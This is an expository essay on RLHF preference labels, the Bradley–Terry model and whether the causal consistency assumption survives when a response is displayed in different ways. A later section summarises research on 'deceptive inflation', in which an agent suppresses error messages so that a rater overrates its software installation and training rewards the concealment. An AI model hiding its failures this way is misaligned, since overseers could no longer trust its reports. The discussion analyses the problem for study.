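# Hidden versions of a response and the consistency assumption in preference labels

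## Preference labels and the consistency assumption

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater preferred. Companies that build chatbots collect many of these labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores a response. The score is meant to predict how well people will like the response. The companies then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, although the rater may also be an AI model.

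The dataset stores each label with the text of the two responses, but the rater judged a particular display of that text. Displays can differ in layout and in whether a response appears whole or cut short, all at once or word by word, alone or at the end of a conversation. Treating the label as a judgment of the text assumes that a different display would not have changed the label. In causal inference, this is part of the consistency assumption.

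### From labels to a reward model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides RLHF into three parts. People compare responses, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and an optimization step trains the language model to produce responses with higher reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train software that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Comparisons are useful because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and telling a better answer from a worse one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

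Preference labels are collected through several kinds of interface. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces, the rater held a conversation with the model and chose between two candidate replies. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers and asked them to choose, and the public site Arena does the same but also allows a tie. Some early projects asked how strong the preference was, on an eight-point scale, and then reduced the rating to a single bit before training. The resulting row has four entries: a prompt x, two responses y and y', and a label that equals 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 if the rater preferred y'. The label can be 1 even when both responses are wrong, since the rater may have picked the less wrong one.

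The usual reward model is a language model with one small layer on top. In Lambert's code for it, the input is the prompt and response, split into tokens (short pieces of text), and a mask that marks which tokens are real and which are padding. The extra layer turns the model's internal state at the last real token into one number, the reward. The reward model therefore receives only the response text, the stored string of characters, and not how it was displayed. It has no input for the typeface, the speed at which words appeared or where the window cut them off, so two displays of the same string get the same score.

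Developers often use preference labels that they did not collect themselves. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a public recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant, takes its rewards from an existing open reward model and collects no new human labels. Such a team has no rating screen of its own to inspect, and published documentation seldom supplies the missing information. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected the data.

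### The Bradley–Terry model

Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons of any kind. They gave each item a positive strength and set the chance that a judge picks one item over another equal to its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its reward, the rule becomes

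P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(x,y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Suppose y has a reward of 3 and y' a reward of 2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose y about 73% of the time. Rewards of 103 and 102 give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%.

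To fit the reward model, developers minimize −log σ(reward of the preferred response − reward of the other), averaged over the rows of the dataset. If the model scores the preferred response 1 higher than the other, the loss for that row is about 0.31. If it scores the preferred response 1 lower, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores toward the right order.

The formula also works in reverse. If 73% of raters choose y, the reward difference must be about 1. Anything that changes the percentage also changes the implied reward difference, even if it has nothing to do with the text. The reward model takes only the text as input, so it can fit the change only as an effect of the text.

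### Labels as potential outcomes

A claim that a text caused a rater's choice is a claim about what the rater would have chosen if the text had been different. Statisticians write such claims in terms of potential outcomes, a notation that Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended beyond randomized experiments. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, explain it with a patient called Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies within five days. Zeus has two potential outcomes, one with the transplant and one without it. If he would have lived without it, the transplant caused his death. Nobody can check this directly, because only the outcome with the transplant was observed.

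*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the rater like a patient in a drug trial. The "treatment" is the prompt together with the two responses, (X, Y, Y'), and the outcome is the label L. Capital letters denote the variables in each row of the data, and small letters denote particular values. Each rater has a potential outcome L(x; y, y') for every possible prompt and pair of responses, but the dataset records only one or a few of these. Every distinct combination of texts is a separate treatment arm, so there are far more arms than the two or few in a drug trial.

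The quantity of interest is E[L(x; y, y')], the average of this potential outcome over raters. It is the share of raters who would prefer y to y' if all of them judged that pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this share equals σ applied to the reward difference, so the share determines the difference.

### Three assumptions and a two-step proof

What a dataset can supply is E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y' = y'], the share of votes for y among the raters who actually received that prompt and pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state three assumptions under which the two shares are equal:

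- Consistency: L = L(X; Y, Y'). The observed label is the potential outcome for the prompt and pair recorded with it.
- Unconfoundedness: L(x; y, y') is independent of (X, Y, Y'), for all x, y and y'. Which texts a rater received carries no information about what that rater would prefer.
- Positivity: 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y' = y') < 1, again for all x, y and y'. Every combination has some chance of coming up, and none is certain to.

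Their Proposition 1 is the equality itself, and the proof has two steps:

Under positivity and unconfoundedness, E[L(x; y, y')] equals E[L(x; y, y') | X = x, Y = y, Y' = y']. By consistency, this equals E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y' = y'].

The first step goes from all raters to those who received this particular combination. Positivity guarantees that there can be such raters, and unconfoundedness guarantees that their potential outcomes are the same on average as everyone else's. This step uses no recorded labels, since both sides of the equation concern L(x; y, y'), which is what raters would choose. Consistency permits the second step, which replaces L(x; y, y') with L, the label recorded in the dataset.

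The reward difference can therefore be computed from the data by applying the inverse of σ to the observed share. An observed share of 73% gives a difference of about 1, as before, but the difference is now supposed to describe the effect of these texts on raters' choices.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar devote most of their paper to ways the other two assumptions fail. Unconfoundedness can fail when raters write their own prompts. Medical experts, for instance, ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and also like such answers more than other people do. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect by simulating two groups of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness, and varying how closely a rater's aim matched the type of prompt. When the match in the training data was perfect, all three of their reward models scored below 55% on test cases where aim and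 prompt type did not match, compared with 64% to 68% where they did.

Positivity cannot hold literally, since most possible pairs of texts never occur in any dataset, so the paper relies on a weaker condition about features of the text. Even that condition can be hard to meet. A second experiment steadily increased the correlation between two features, truthfulness and instruction-following, in the training data. On test pairs that broke the correlation, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

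The paper gives consistency no such scrutiny. The main text states the assumption, and the appendices restate it, use it in the proofs and assert that the observed label satisfies it, but neither contains an example or experiment in which it fails. The closest is a footnote, which allows that raters might systematically value the response on the left above the one on the right, an effect of the display, and then notes that people usually assume a single reward function for both positions. Stopping there is reasonable for a paper mainly about who judges which texts, but the second step of the proof still needs the assumption.

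### Interference and hidden versions

An older assumption, which Rubin described in 1980 as the stable unit treatment value assumption, makes it easier to see what could go wrong. It requires each unit, meaning whoever receives the treatment, to have exactly one potential outcome under each treatment. Imbens and Rubin (2010), in *Causality*, split this into two requirements.

One is that units do not interfere with each other, so one unit's outcome does not depend on the treatment others receive. Hernán and Robins give Zeus a relative, Hera, who may also need a heart. If news of her transplant would upset Zeus so badly that he would not survive his own, then "the effect of a transplant on Zeus" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what happens to Hera. Raters would interfere with each other if they could see each other's votes. It is also interference when a rater judges one pair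 more harshly because the previous pair was excellent, since Imbens and Rubin count the same person at another time as a different unit.

The other requirement is that the treatment has no hidden versions. Surgeons differ in skill, so Zeus might live if Asclepios performed his heart transplant and die if Hygieia did. If a hospital records both operations as "heart transplant", it is using one name for two treatments, and Zeus has no single potential outcome under that name. Having different surgeons is not a problem if Zeus would have the same outcome whoever operated. This milder condition, that all versions under one description lead to the same outcome, is called treatment-variation irrelevance, a term that Hernán and Robins credit to VanderWeele. Epidemiologists sometimes use "consistency" for the requirement about versions too, though specialists dispute whether consistency is what fails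 when versions differ.

A dataset can meet one of these requirements and violate the other. Raters do not interfere with each other if each judges a single pair alone, without seeing anyone else's vote, but they may still see quite different displays.

Randomization does not remove hidden versions either. Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, imagine an ideal trial of cycling and weight loss, with unlimited participants and perfect compliance. The trial randomly assigns people either to ride 30 miles a week on the local bike path or not to ride. Unknown to the researchers, part of the path is hilly and part is flat. Some people would lose weight only on the hills, and others only on the flat, where they ride faster. Each participant therefore has three potential outcomes (for hilly riding, flat riding and no riding), but the study is designed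 for two. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation of prompts and responses the gold standard for preference data, and it would ensure unconfoundedness. But it would not remove an unrecorded difference in how the responses appeared, just as random assignment in the cycling trial does not remove the difference between hilly and flat riding.

### One answer, two displays

For preference labels, the versions of treatment are the different ways a response can be displayed to a rater. The displayed version of a response is what the rater saw of its text, including how much was shown, how it was rendered, its timing and its surroundings. A displayed version is hidden if the dataset does not record it, so that different displays are stored as one response.

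The notation can't show whether hidden versions of a response change labels, because that depends on the raters. Imbens and Rubin say that the stability assumption in general has to be justified by prior knowledge of the subject. There is little such knowledge about rating screens. Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science" and the effects of subtle changes "not well-studied". For example, he says a user may think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast.

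In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen (2026) studied compar:IA, the French government's chatbot arena, where the speed did vary while the text stayed the same. Visitors to the site vote on answers without knowing which models wrote them. When a prompt came up repeatedly, the site randomly either had the model write a new answer, which appeared on the screen as it was produced, or displayed an earlier answer by the same model all at once. So one voter could watch an answer appear gradually, and a later voter with the same prompt could see the same answer already complete. If both also saw the same rival answer, their two rows of data have identical text for x, y and y'. Both rows then have the same potential outcome, L(x; y, y'), and a reward model gives y one score. But the two voters may not have judged the same response, since y was displayed differently to each.

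## What counts as the same response

Whether the two compar:IA voters judged the same response depends on which features have to match. Several choices are possible, because a response changes form repeatedly between the model and the rater.

### From the model to the rater

A language model produces a sequence of tokens, which software decodes into text. Decoding loses information because many token sequences decode to the same text, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the text. If a model's vocabulary contains "unhappy", "un" and "happy", the model can produce "unhappy" as one token or two, and a reader can't tell which it did.

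The chatbot's software then edits the characters. It may remove the markers that end a turn, or the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. One copy of the result goes to the rater's screen and another to the dataset.

The dataset's copy of a response may change again before release. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which people compared chatbot answers written with and without details of their own lives. Its release protocol replaces the names of people, organizations and places with numbered placeholders. If a rater liked an answer because it mentioned her favourite café, that detail would be missing from the text stored beside her label. The protocol therefore withholds a comparison if the removal changes the basis of the preference. The compar:IA site drops a whole conversation, including its votes, when an AI filter detects personal data in it, which happens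 in about 5% of conversations (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). The team is looking into masking single passages instead but worries that this could distort the meaning. Other public collections of chatbot conversations have gone through automated redaction (*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, 2026).

The characters usually pass through a renderer before they reach the screen. Chatbots often write in Markdown, a plain-text format in which symbols stand for formatting. Two asterisks on each side of a word, for example, make it bold. The renderer turns the symbols into a formatted page. Different renderers can display the same text differently, because the original description of Markdown left many cases open. *CommonMark Spec* (MacFarlane, 2024), a later attempt at a precise standard, lists some of them. If a list switches from numbers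 to bullets halfway down, some programs display one list and others display two. Nothing in Markdown counts as a syntax error, so people often don't notice the difference right away.

The rater's window shows part of the page, and a phone shows less than a laptop. The words may appear gradually or all at once, promptly or after a delay. The rater also decides how much to read.

### The same characters

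Preference datasets identify a response by its characters. Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, defended a similar view of literature in *Languages of Art* (1968). He argued that a novel or poem is its text, and that two copies have the same text if their spelling and punctuation match exactly. *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the shapes of the letters make no difference, since any "a" can stand in for any other. Goodman applied this view to a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which a Frenchman, Pierre Menard, tries to write a novel that matches *Don Quixote* word for word. In Goodman's view, Menard produces another copy of Cervantes's work, though he may also suggest a new way to interpret it.

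The idea rests on a distinction the philosopher C. S. Peirce drew in 1906. A printed page may contain "the" twenty times, yet in another sense "the" is only one word. Peirce called the one word a type and the twenty marks on the page its tokens, or instances. (These are not the tokens that a language model produces.) In Peirce's terms, a response text is a type, and each display of it is an instance.

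Spelling does not always settle which type a mark belongs to. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, discusses the letters c-a-r, which form one word in English and another in French, where they mean "because". Philip Hugly and Charles Sayward concluded that a mark is an instance of an expression only relative to a language and a "tokening system", such as Morse code. Markdown is a convention of this kind, in which asterisks can mean bold type instead of literal asterisks. David Kaplan objected to identifying words by their spelling because one word can have several spellings, as with "doubt", which was once spelled "dout".

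The character criterion fails for preference labels when rendering changes whether a response answers the question. Suppose a user asks how to make a word bold in Markdown, and the response is the word "hello" with two asterisks on each side. Shown as plain text, the example is correct. A renderer turns it into a bold "hello" with no asterisks, so the reader can't see what to type. Both displays come from the same characters, but only the plain text answers the question.

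Goodman could accept this without giving up his view, because he separated what makes something the same work from how good it is. A miserable performance of a symphony with no wrong notes still counts as a performance of that symphony, and he knew that listeners care which performance they hear. Comparing characters may well be the right way to decide whether two texts are the same, but a rater is more like a listener judging a particular performance than someone checking it against the score.

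### Structure, pixels and information

Under a looser criterion, two responses are the same if their characters describe the same structure, even if the characters differ. In Markdown, a line of three asterisks, three hyphens or three underscores produces the same horizontal rule, so counting these as three different responses seems pedantic. *Refining our Notion of What Text Really Is* (Renear, Mylonas and Durand, 1996) examines the thesis that a text is an ordered hierarchy of parts, such as chapters, paragraphs and quotations. Two copies of *Moby-Dick* have the same text even if one is in Times and the other in Palatino, but not if their sentences are in a different order.

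Verse is a problem for this criterion. Renear and his co-authors, who had once supported the thesis, found counterexamples to every version of it. In some poems, for example, a sentence runs past the end of a line, so sentences and lines overlap and neither fits inside the other. Verse also shows why a shared structure is not enough for preference labels. Suppose a chatbot writes a four-line poem with a single line break after each line. Markdown treats these as "soft" breaks within one paragraph, but the standard lets a renderer offer an option to show them as real line breaks, as a participant in the CommonMark forum thread *Default line break handling is inconvenient* pointed out. The rater sees a poem if that option is on, but may see a paragraph of prose if it is off.

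Requiring the same pixels would separate the poem from the paragraph, but it is too strict, because it would also separate the two copies of *Moby-Dick* and any response seen on two sizes of phone. It is also too lenient, because a screenshot of a finished answer looks the same whether the answer took one second or twenty.

Two responses could count as the same if the rater takes in the same information from both. This definition is closer to what people judge, but that information is hard to observe, and the definition can ignore differences that matter. A patient rater can read every word of an answer in pale grey type and still prefer the same answer in black. A rater who stops after the first paragraph can take in the same information from two answers whose endings contradict each other.

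The remaining option is to count two responses as the same when they affect the label equally. By itself, this would treat some different answers as the same. If a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, for example, "Sydney" and "Melbourne" might lose to "Canberra" equally often. Comparing effects on the label can still be a sensible way to compare two displays of one text.

### A substitution test

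The working test takes one response text and two displays of it, d and d′. For a given question to the raters, the displays count as the same response if swapping them leaves the label probabilities unchanged:

P(L = 1 | show d) = P(L = 1 | show d′)

Suppose the same response can be displayed in two ways, d and d′, while the prompt, the rival response, the rival's display and the raters stay fixed. If the probability that raters prefer the response differs between d and d′, they are relevant versions, and a dataset that stores them as one response has combined two treatments that affect the label differently.

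The equation should hold for every rival that matters, since a much worse rival can hide a real difference. Suppose a response has a reward of 3 in one display and 2.5 in the other. Against a rival with a reward of −3, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters choose the response 99.8% and 99.6% of the time, respectively. Hardly any experiment would detect that difference. Against a rival with a reward of 2.75, the figures are 56% and 44%.

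In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) gave a formal definition of this kind for images. They put two images in the same "causal class" if showing either one gives the same probability of some behaviour. Their definition depends on changing the image while leaving everything else unchanged. In their main example, a hidden factor both puts a vertical bar in an image and makes the behaviour more likely. Vertical bars therefore predict the behaviour, but drawing one into an image doesn't affect the behaviour, while drawing in a horizontal bar does.

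The word "show" in the equation imposes the same requirement. For example, phone users might choose a response 60% of the time and laptop users 70%, whatever the layout. If phones always use the narrow layout and laptops always use the wide one, the choice rates for the two layouts will differ by ten percentage points in the dataset. But giving a phone user the wide layout would not change their chance of choosing the response, so the two layouts pass the test.

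We also have to compare probabilities, not single labels, because raters contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged the same stored pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Even when they had first called one response "much better", they chose it again only 74% of the time. A steady preference can produce numbers like these. Someone who independently picks y with probability 0.8 each time will make the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. One changed vote after a change of display is therefore very weak evidence that the display affected the choice.

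### Which raters, which question, which use

Two displays can pass the test with some raters and fail it with others. A blind rater using a screen reader hears no difference between two fonts. An AI rater that receives only the characters is also unaffected by fonts and window sizes, but it may react to how software has split the text into tokens, which no person can see. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) defines "tokenization invariance" as the ideal that a model's output depends on the string and not on how it is split, and measures how far models depart from this ideal. If an AI rater lacks this invariance, two ways of splitting the same response can be two versions for that rater.

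An average across raters can also hide differences between them. Suppose bold type makes half the raters 10 percentage points more likely to choose a response and the other half 10 points less likely. The overall probability stays the same, so the versions with and without bold type count as the same response for the group, even though the bold type affects every rater. Treatment-variation irrelevance is a stricter test, which requires each rater's potential outcome to stay the same. The average is enough for a reward model that predicts the share of votes in this group, but not for one that adapts to individual users.

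Whether two responses count as the same also depends on what raters are asked. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* told participants to judge only which response they would prefer to receive, and a long wait could reasonably affect that choice. If they were asked which response contained fewer factual errors, the wait should make no difference, though it might if it made them impatient. The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger similarly made sameness relative to questions, in a theory summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens*, an older entry than Liebesman's. For example, "What is its freezing point?" has the same answer for every sample of mercury, while the answer to "Where was it on June 13th, 2005?" differs between samples.

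How exact the equality has to be depends on what the label is used for. If a display moves a response's share of the vote from 73% to 74%, its implied reward advantage rises from about 0.99 to 1.05. A developer who only wants to know which of the two responses is better can ignore that change, but it may matter to one who uses the reward model to pick the best of a hundred nearly equal drafts, since an error of 0.05 could change the winner.

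### Is the test circular?

Developers use the consistency assumption to conclude that different displays of the same response would get the same label. If displays are defined as the same response whenever they would get the same label, this conclusion is true by definition and therefore uninformative.

The definition depends on what would happen if someone swapped the displays, so an experiment can show that a grouping is wrong. A developer who treats all fonts as one display is making a prediction that an experiment with randomly assigned fonts could refute. The definition would be empty if people applied it after the fact to whatever labels came in. A correct grouping is also useful. Once Chalupka and colleagues know the effect of one image in a causal class, they can predict the effect of any other image in that class.

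Part of the objection is right. A developer can't use the test to learn in advance which displays are equivalent. Declaring two displays equivalent without swapping them or having good independent knowledge of the raters assumes what needs support. The test would also be a poor definition of "response" in the ordinary sense, because the same text could count as one response with one group of raters and two with another. Characters are still the better criterion for that sense. The substitution test is useful for the narrower job of deciding whether labels collected under different displays can go into one dataset as labels of the same thing.

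### Four cases

Bold type and visible asterisks probably don't count as the same response when the question is which answer people would rather receive, because stray symbols make a page harder to read and look like a mistake. Raters who check only whether a date is correct might choose the same way under both displays. In the Markdown lesson with the bold "hello", the two displays are different responses under either question, because the asterisks are the answer. These are guesses, but experiments have measured the effect of rendering on ordinary text.

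A response changed from Times to Palatino probably counts as the same response for almost any question about its content. Other font changes can matter. A diagram made of keyboard characters lines up only in a fixed-width font, and a font without Chinese characters may show a Chinese answer as a row of empty boxes.

The last paragraph of a response may lie below the bottom edge of the window on one screen but be visible on a larger one. If all the raters scroll down, the two displays may well count as the same response. If some don't, the result depends on what the paragraph contains. Missing a polite closing offer of further help would hardly matter, but raters who miss "Do not take this medicine if you are pregnant" may mark the response down for leaving out a warning that it contains.

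A response that arrives after 20 seconds has the same characters, structure and final pixels as one that arrives immediately. Someone who wanted a quick answer may still like it less, while someone else may take the wait as a sign of careful work. If the two reactions balance, the two displays would count as the same response by the group's average preference, even though the delay changed how much each person liked the response.

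### Different texts that look alike

In all four cases, one text is displayed in several ways. Different texts can also look the same when displayed. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, includes some characters that take up no visible space, so two responses can look identical but be different strings. Differences in links are more serious. Markdown displays the words the reader clicks on but hides the address, so two responses that say "download it here" look the same even if one address belongs to the manufacturer and the other to a criminal. Hidden reasoning has the same effect if the developer stores everything the model wrote but the rater sees only the final answer.

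Recording the display would separate the rows of the two compar:IA voters, but it wouldn't help when a rater can't tell a safe link from a dangerous one. The text with the safe link and the text with the dangerous one may each have a definite potential outcome, and consistency may hold for both. The labels still can't reflect the difference in safety, because the rater couldn't detect it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when developers train on such labels. Their rater sees an observation of what an AI system did, forms a belief about what really happened, and chooses according to the value he or she expects. Standard training assumes that the rater saw everything. When the observation follows deterministically from the events, the value that training assigns to a sequence of events s is

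G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

O(s) is what the rater observes, B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability the rater then gives to events s′, and G(s′) is the true value of those events.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a certain package, either the agent never tried to install it, or it tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose the true value is 0 for not trying, −2 for a failure with a visible error and −3 for a hidden failure, and that a rater who sees no mention of the package thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure. The expected value of that log is then 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.3.

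A fully informed rater would choose the hidden failure over the visible one with probability σ(−3 + 2) = σ(−1), or about 27%. A rater who sees only the logs would choose it with probability σ(−0.3 + 2) = σ(1.7), or about 85%. Training therefore rewards the agent for hiding its errors. A more suspicious rater, who put the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds, would favour the visible failure.

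Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the agent looks better by making the rater overestimate it more. They also describe an opposite fault, overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value so that the rater will underestimate it less. For example, an agent might print a long log that the rater doesn't want to read, just to show that an installation worked. They prove that if no behaviour both looks best to the rater and is truly best, then the one that looks best has at least one of these faults compared with the one that is best. The proof assumes deterministic observations.

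Modelling the rater's beliefs correctly helps, but not always. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that took the beliefs into account found it in three. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. The rater's choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two cases, and more votes on the same logs would not separate them.

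This analysis suits the dangerous link and the hidden reasoning, where the rater has to guess at something they cannot see. It fits the compar:IA voters less well. The general framework allows one sequence of events to produce different observations at random, but a display can influence the choice only by changing what the rater believes about the events. Pale grey type and a 20-second wait need not change any belief about what a response contains. Including them would require counting eye strain and waiting among the events that the rater values. Lang and colleagues also assume a single rater with fixed values and no changing moods, so the model cannot represent two voters who react to the same delay in opposite ways.

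## Whether it is consistency that fails

Suppose a rater, Ana, compares two answers to a question about baking bread. She prefers answer y if the site renders its Markdown, but the other answer if the site shows y's raw asterisks. The dataset stores the same text for y in both cases. The two displays fail the substitution test for Ana, and specialists in causal inference would agree that mixing them can mislead. But they have argued since 2009 about which assumption has failed, and the conclusion affects what a developer should fix.

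To compare the positions, let L_i(y, d) be the label that rater i would give if the site showed y in display d. The prompt, the rival and the rival's display stay fixed. For Ana, L(y, rendered) = 1 and L(y, raw) = 0. The dataset has no column for d, so its users have to work with L_i(y), the rater's label for the text.

### A definition or an assumption

Stephen Cole and Constantine Frangakis started the argument in 2009 by asking, in the title of a paper, whether the consistency statement is a definition or an assumption. Hernán and Robins show why it can look like a definition. If someone takes aspirin and dies, death seems to be their outcome under aspirin by definition. Likewise, if Ana saw y and voted for it, her label for y seems to be 1.

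Read this way, consistency can't be wrong, but it also predicts nothing. A developer wants L(y) = 1 to mean that Ana would choose y if she saw it again, and that is false if the next screen doesn't render the asterisks as formatting. Cole and Frangakis concluded that consistency is an assumption, and so did the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele later that year. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2010) writes in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* that both papers use the assumption to rule out side effects of the treatment on the outcome. For Ana, the clutter of stray asterisks would be such a side effect.

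### VanderWeele's two conditions

VanderWeele split the assumption in two. Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, a set of slides for sociologists, gives the formulas. For labels, they become:

- Treatment-variation irrelevance: L_i(y, d) = L_i(y, d′) for all displays d and d′ of y.
- Consistency: if rater i received y, then L_i = L_i(y, d) for some display d of y.

If the first condition holds, a researcher can drop d and write L_i(y) for the common value. The second requires only that the observed label be the potential outcome for one of the displays. Ana's case fails the first condition, because her label would be 1 under one display and 0 under the other, but it meets the second, because her vote is the potential outcome for whichever display she saw. In VanderWeele's terms, the two displays violate treatment-variation irrelevance but not consistency.

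This weaker form of consistency can still fail. Suppose a privacy filter replaces the name of a bakery in y with a placeholder after Ana has voted. The stored string never appeared on her screen, so her label need not match any display of it. A bug that attaches her vote to the wrong row would have the same effect, and recording the display would fix neither problem.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's proof needs both conditions. Their potential outcome L(x; y, y′) has no argument for the display, so it has a definite value only if treatment-variation irrelevance holds. The weaker consistency condition then equates that value with the recorded label. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) expresses treatment-variation irrelevance in terms of functions. In its example, a child's outcome depends on whether an activity was homework, music or sports, so the outcome is not a function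 of a broad category that covers all three. Similarly, L(y) is not a function for Ana, because it would have to give two outputs for the same input.

VanderWeele has also used "consistency" in the wider sense. In *eAppendix for “On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework”*, he writes that multiple versions of a treatment violate the consistency assumption, because the potential outcome is not well defined until someone specifies the version. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what the word means. A developer who reads that "consistency holds" needs to check whether the writer also means that the display makes no difference.

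Ana always gives the same label to the same display, but real raters sometimes change their minds about an identical screen. The formulas can't represent this if each rater has one fixed label per display. Lundberg therefore gives a second form of treatment-variation irrelevance, which only requires L_i(y, d) and L_i(y, d′) to have the same distribution. For a label that is either 1 or 0, this amounts to applying the substitution test to each rater separately. *Causal assumptions*, a set of Oxford course notes, mentions a similar weakening of Rubin's assumption by the statistician Philip Dawid, who replaced "value" in its name with "distribution".

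*Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses distributions for a different comparison. Under its definition, consistency holds if a person's outcome has the same distribution when the treatment arises naturally as when someone imposes it. Suppose the site normally renders y 90% of the time, so that Ana chooses it with probability 0.9. If a researcher shows her y and renders it only half the time, the probability falls to 0.5, and consistency in this sense fails. If the researcher keeps the usual 90%, consistency holds, even though rendering affects her choice as much as before.

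### Pearl's theorem

Pearl (2010) argues that consistency is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals, not an assumption, and that it holds even when different versions of a treatment have side effects.

The theorem follows from the way Pearl defines a counterfactual. His models contain an equation for each variable. A simple model of a rating site might have

L = f(Y, D, U),

where Y is the text, D is the display and U is everything else that affects the rater's choice. To find L_y, the label if the text had been y, one replaces the equation that normally determines the text with Y = y, leaves the other equations alone and computes L. If the text was already y, the replacement changes nothing. Therefore,

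if Y = y, then L_y = L.

Suppose Ana saw y with bare asterisks and voted against it. The text was already y, so setting it to y changes neither the asterisks nor her vote. The proof does not require the assumption that displays are equivalent.

On this view, the mistake is in the developer's model. A developer who assumes that only the text and the rater affect the label has left out D. Pearl wants researchers to put warnings about side effects into the graph or the equations. In Lundberg's summary of the position, a causal question is vague only if the graph is too imprecise and therefore wrong.

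Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, applied the argument to a dispute in public health. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman had argued that studies of obesity and mortality violate consistency, because different ways of reaching the same body mass index could lead to different mortality. Pearl replied that they had confused a state with the means of producing it. Changing the air pressure in a tyre requires changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas, each of which has side effects, yet people still talk sensibly about how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. Pearl's notation do(X = x) stands for a minimal, hypothetical intervention that sets X to x and disturbs nothing else.

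The comparison is less convincing for a response text. Air pressure affects the ride in the same way however it came about, but a text reaches a rater only through some display, which is part of how it has its effect. In Pearl's model, do(Y = y) still has a definite result, but that result depends on the display the site would normally produce, so another site could give a different result for the same text. Pearl values effects that carry over between settings, such as the effect of smoking on cancer, which doesn't depend on how a country advertises cigarettes. If displays matter, the effect of a text on votes doesn't carry over in this way.

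Pearl also accepts that a partly specified action has no single effect. "Paint the wall red or blue" leads to a range of outcomes without further assumptions, and "show Ana y, rendered or raw" is the same kind of instruction. The theorem guarantees that Ana's vote is the one she would give under the display she got, but it doesn't provide one value for both displays.

### Well-defined interventions

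Hernán and Robins keep consistency as a condition that researchers have to justify, and they divide it into two parts. First, the potential outcome must be defined precisely, which requires describing the treatments under comparison in enough detail to make them well-defined interventions. Second, that outcome must be linked to the observed one, which requires those interventions to correspond to the versions of treatment in the data.

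For Ana, "show y" is too vague. A developer could change it to "show all of y, with the Markdown rendered". But if the labels came from screens that showed bare asterisks, the second requirement would still fail, because the new description, though precise, wouldn't match what the raters saw.

In a 2016 paper, Hernán advised researchers to specify versions "until no meaningful vagueness remains". Lundberg works through Hernán's example, the London cholera epidemic of 1854. "Drinking water" becomes a swig of fresh water from the Broad Street pump between 31 August and 10 September, compared with drinking only from other pumps, and with no rehydration treatment if diarrhoea starts. Describing a rating screen in similar detail could take pages.

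Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) found the requirement itself unclear. In *Authors’ Reply to*, a letter to VanderWeele and others, they asked what an intervention is and what makes one well defined. VanderWeele answers in an appendix that an intervention is well defined, for a given outcome and population, if the specified state, the rest of the universe and the laws of nature together entail one outcome, or one distribution of outcomes, for each person. A developer can therefore stop adding detail to the description once it meets this condition, and can leave out the typeface, for example, if no rater's label depends on it.

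Whether consistency fails also depends on how fine the outcome measure is. VanderWeele points out that recording only whether blood pressure is above or below 130 can remove an ambiguity that matters for the exact reading. Similarly, a display might move a rater from "much better" to "slightly better" without changing which response she picks. A developer can ignore that display if they keep only the choice, but not if they train on the strength of the preference.

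The philosopher Zili Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, adds a second requirement, that the effect of interest be well defined and the intervention be a suitable way to identify it. A display that cuts y off after its first line is easy to describe exactly, but it would be a poor way to find out what raters think of the whole answer.

### How far the sceptics go

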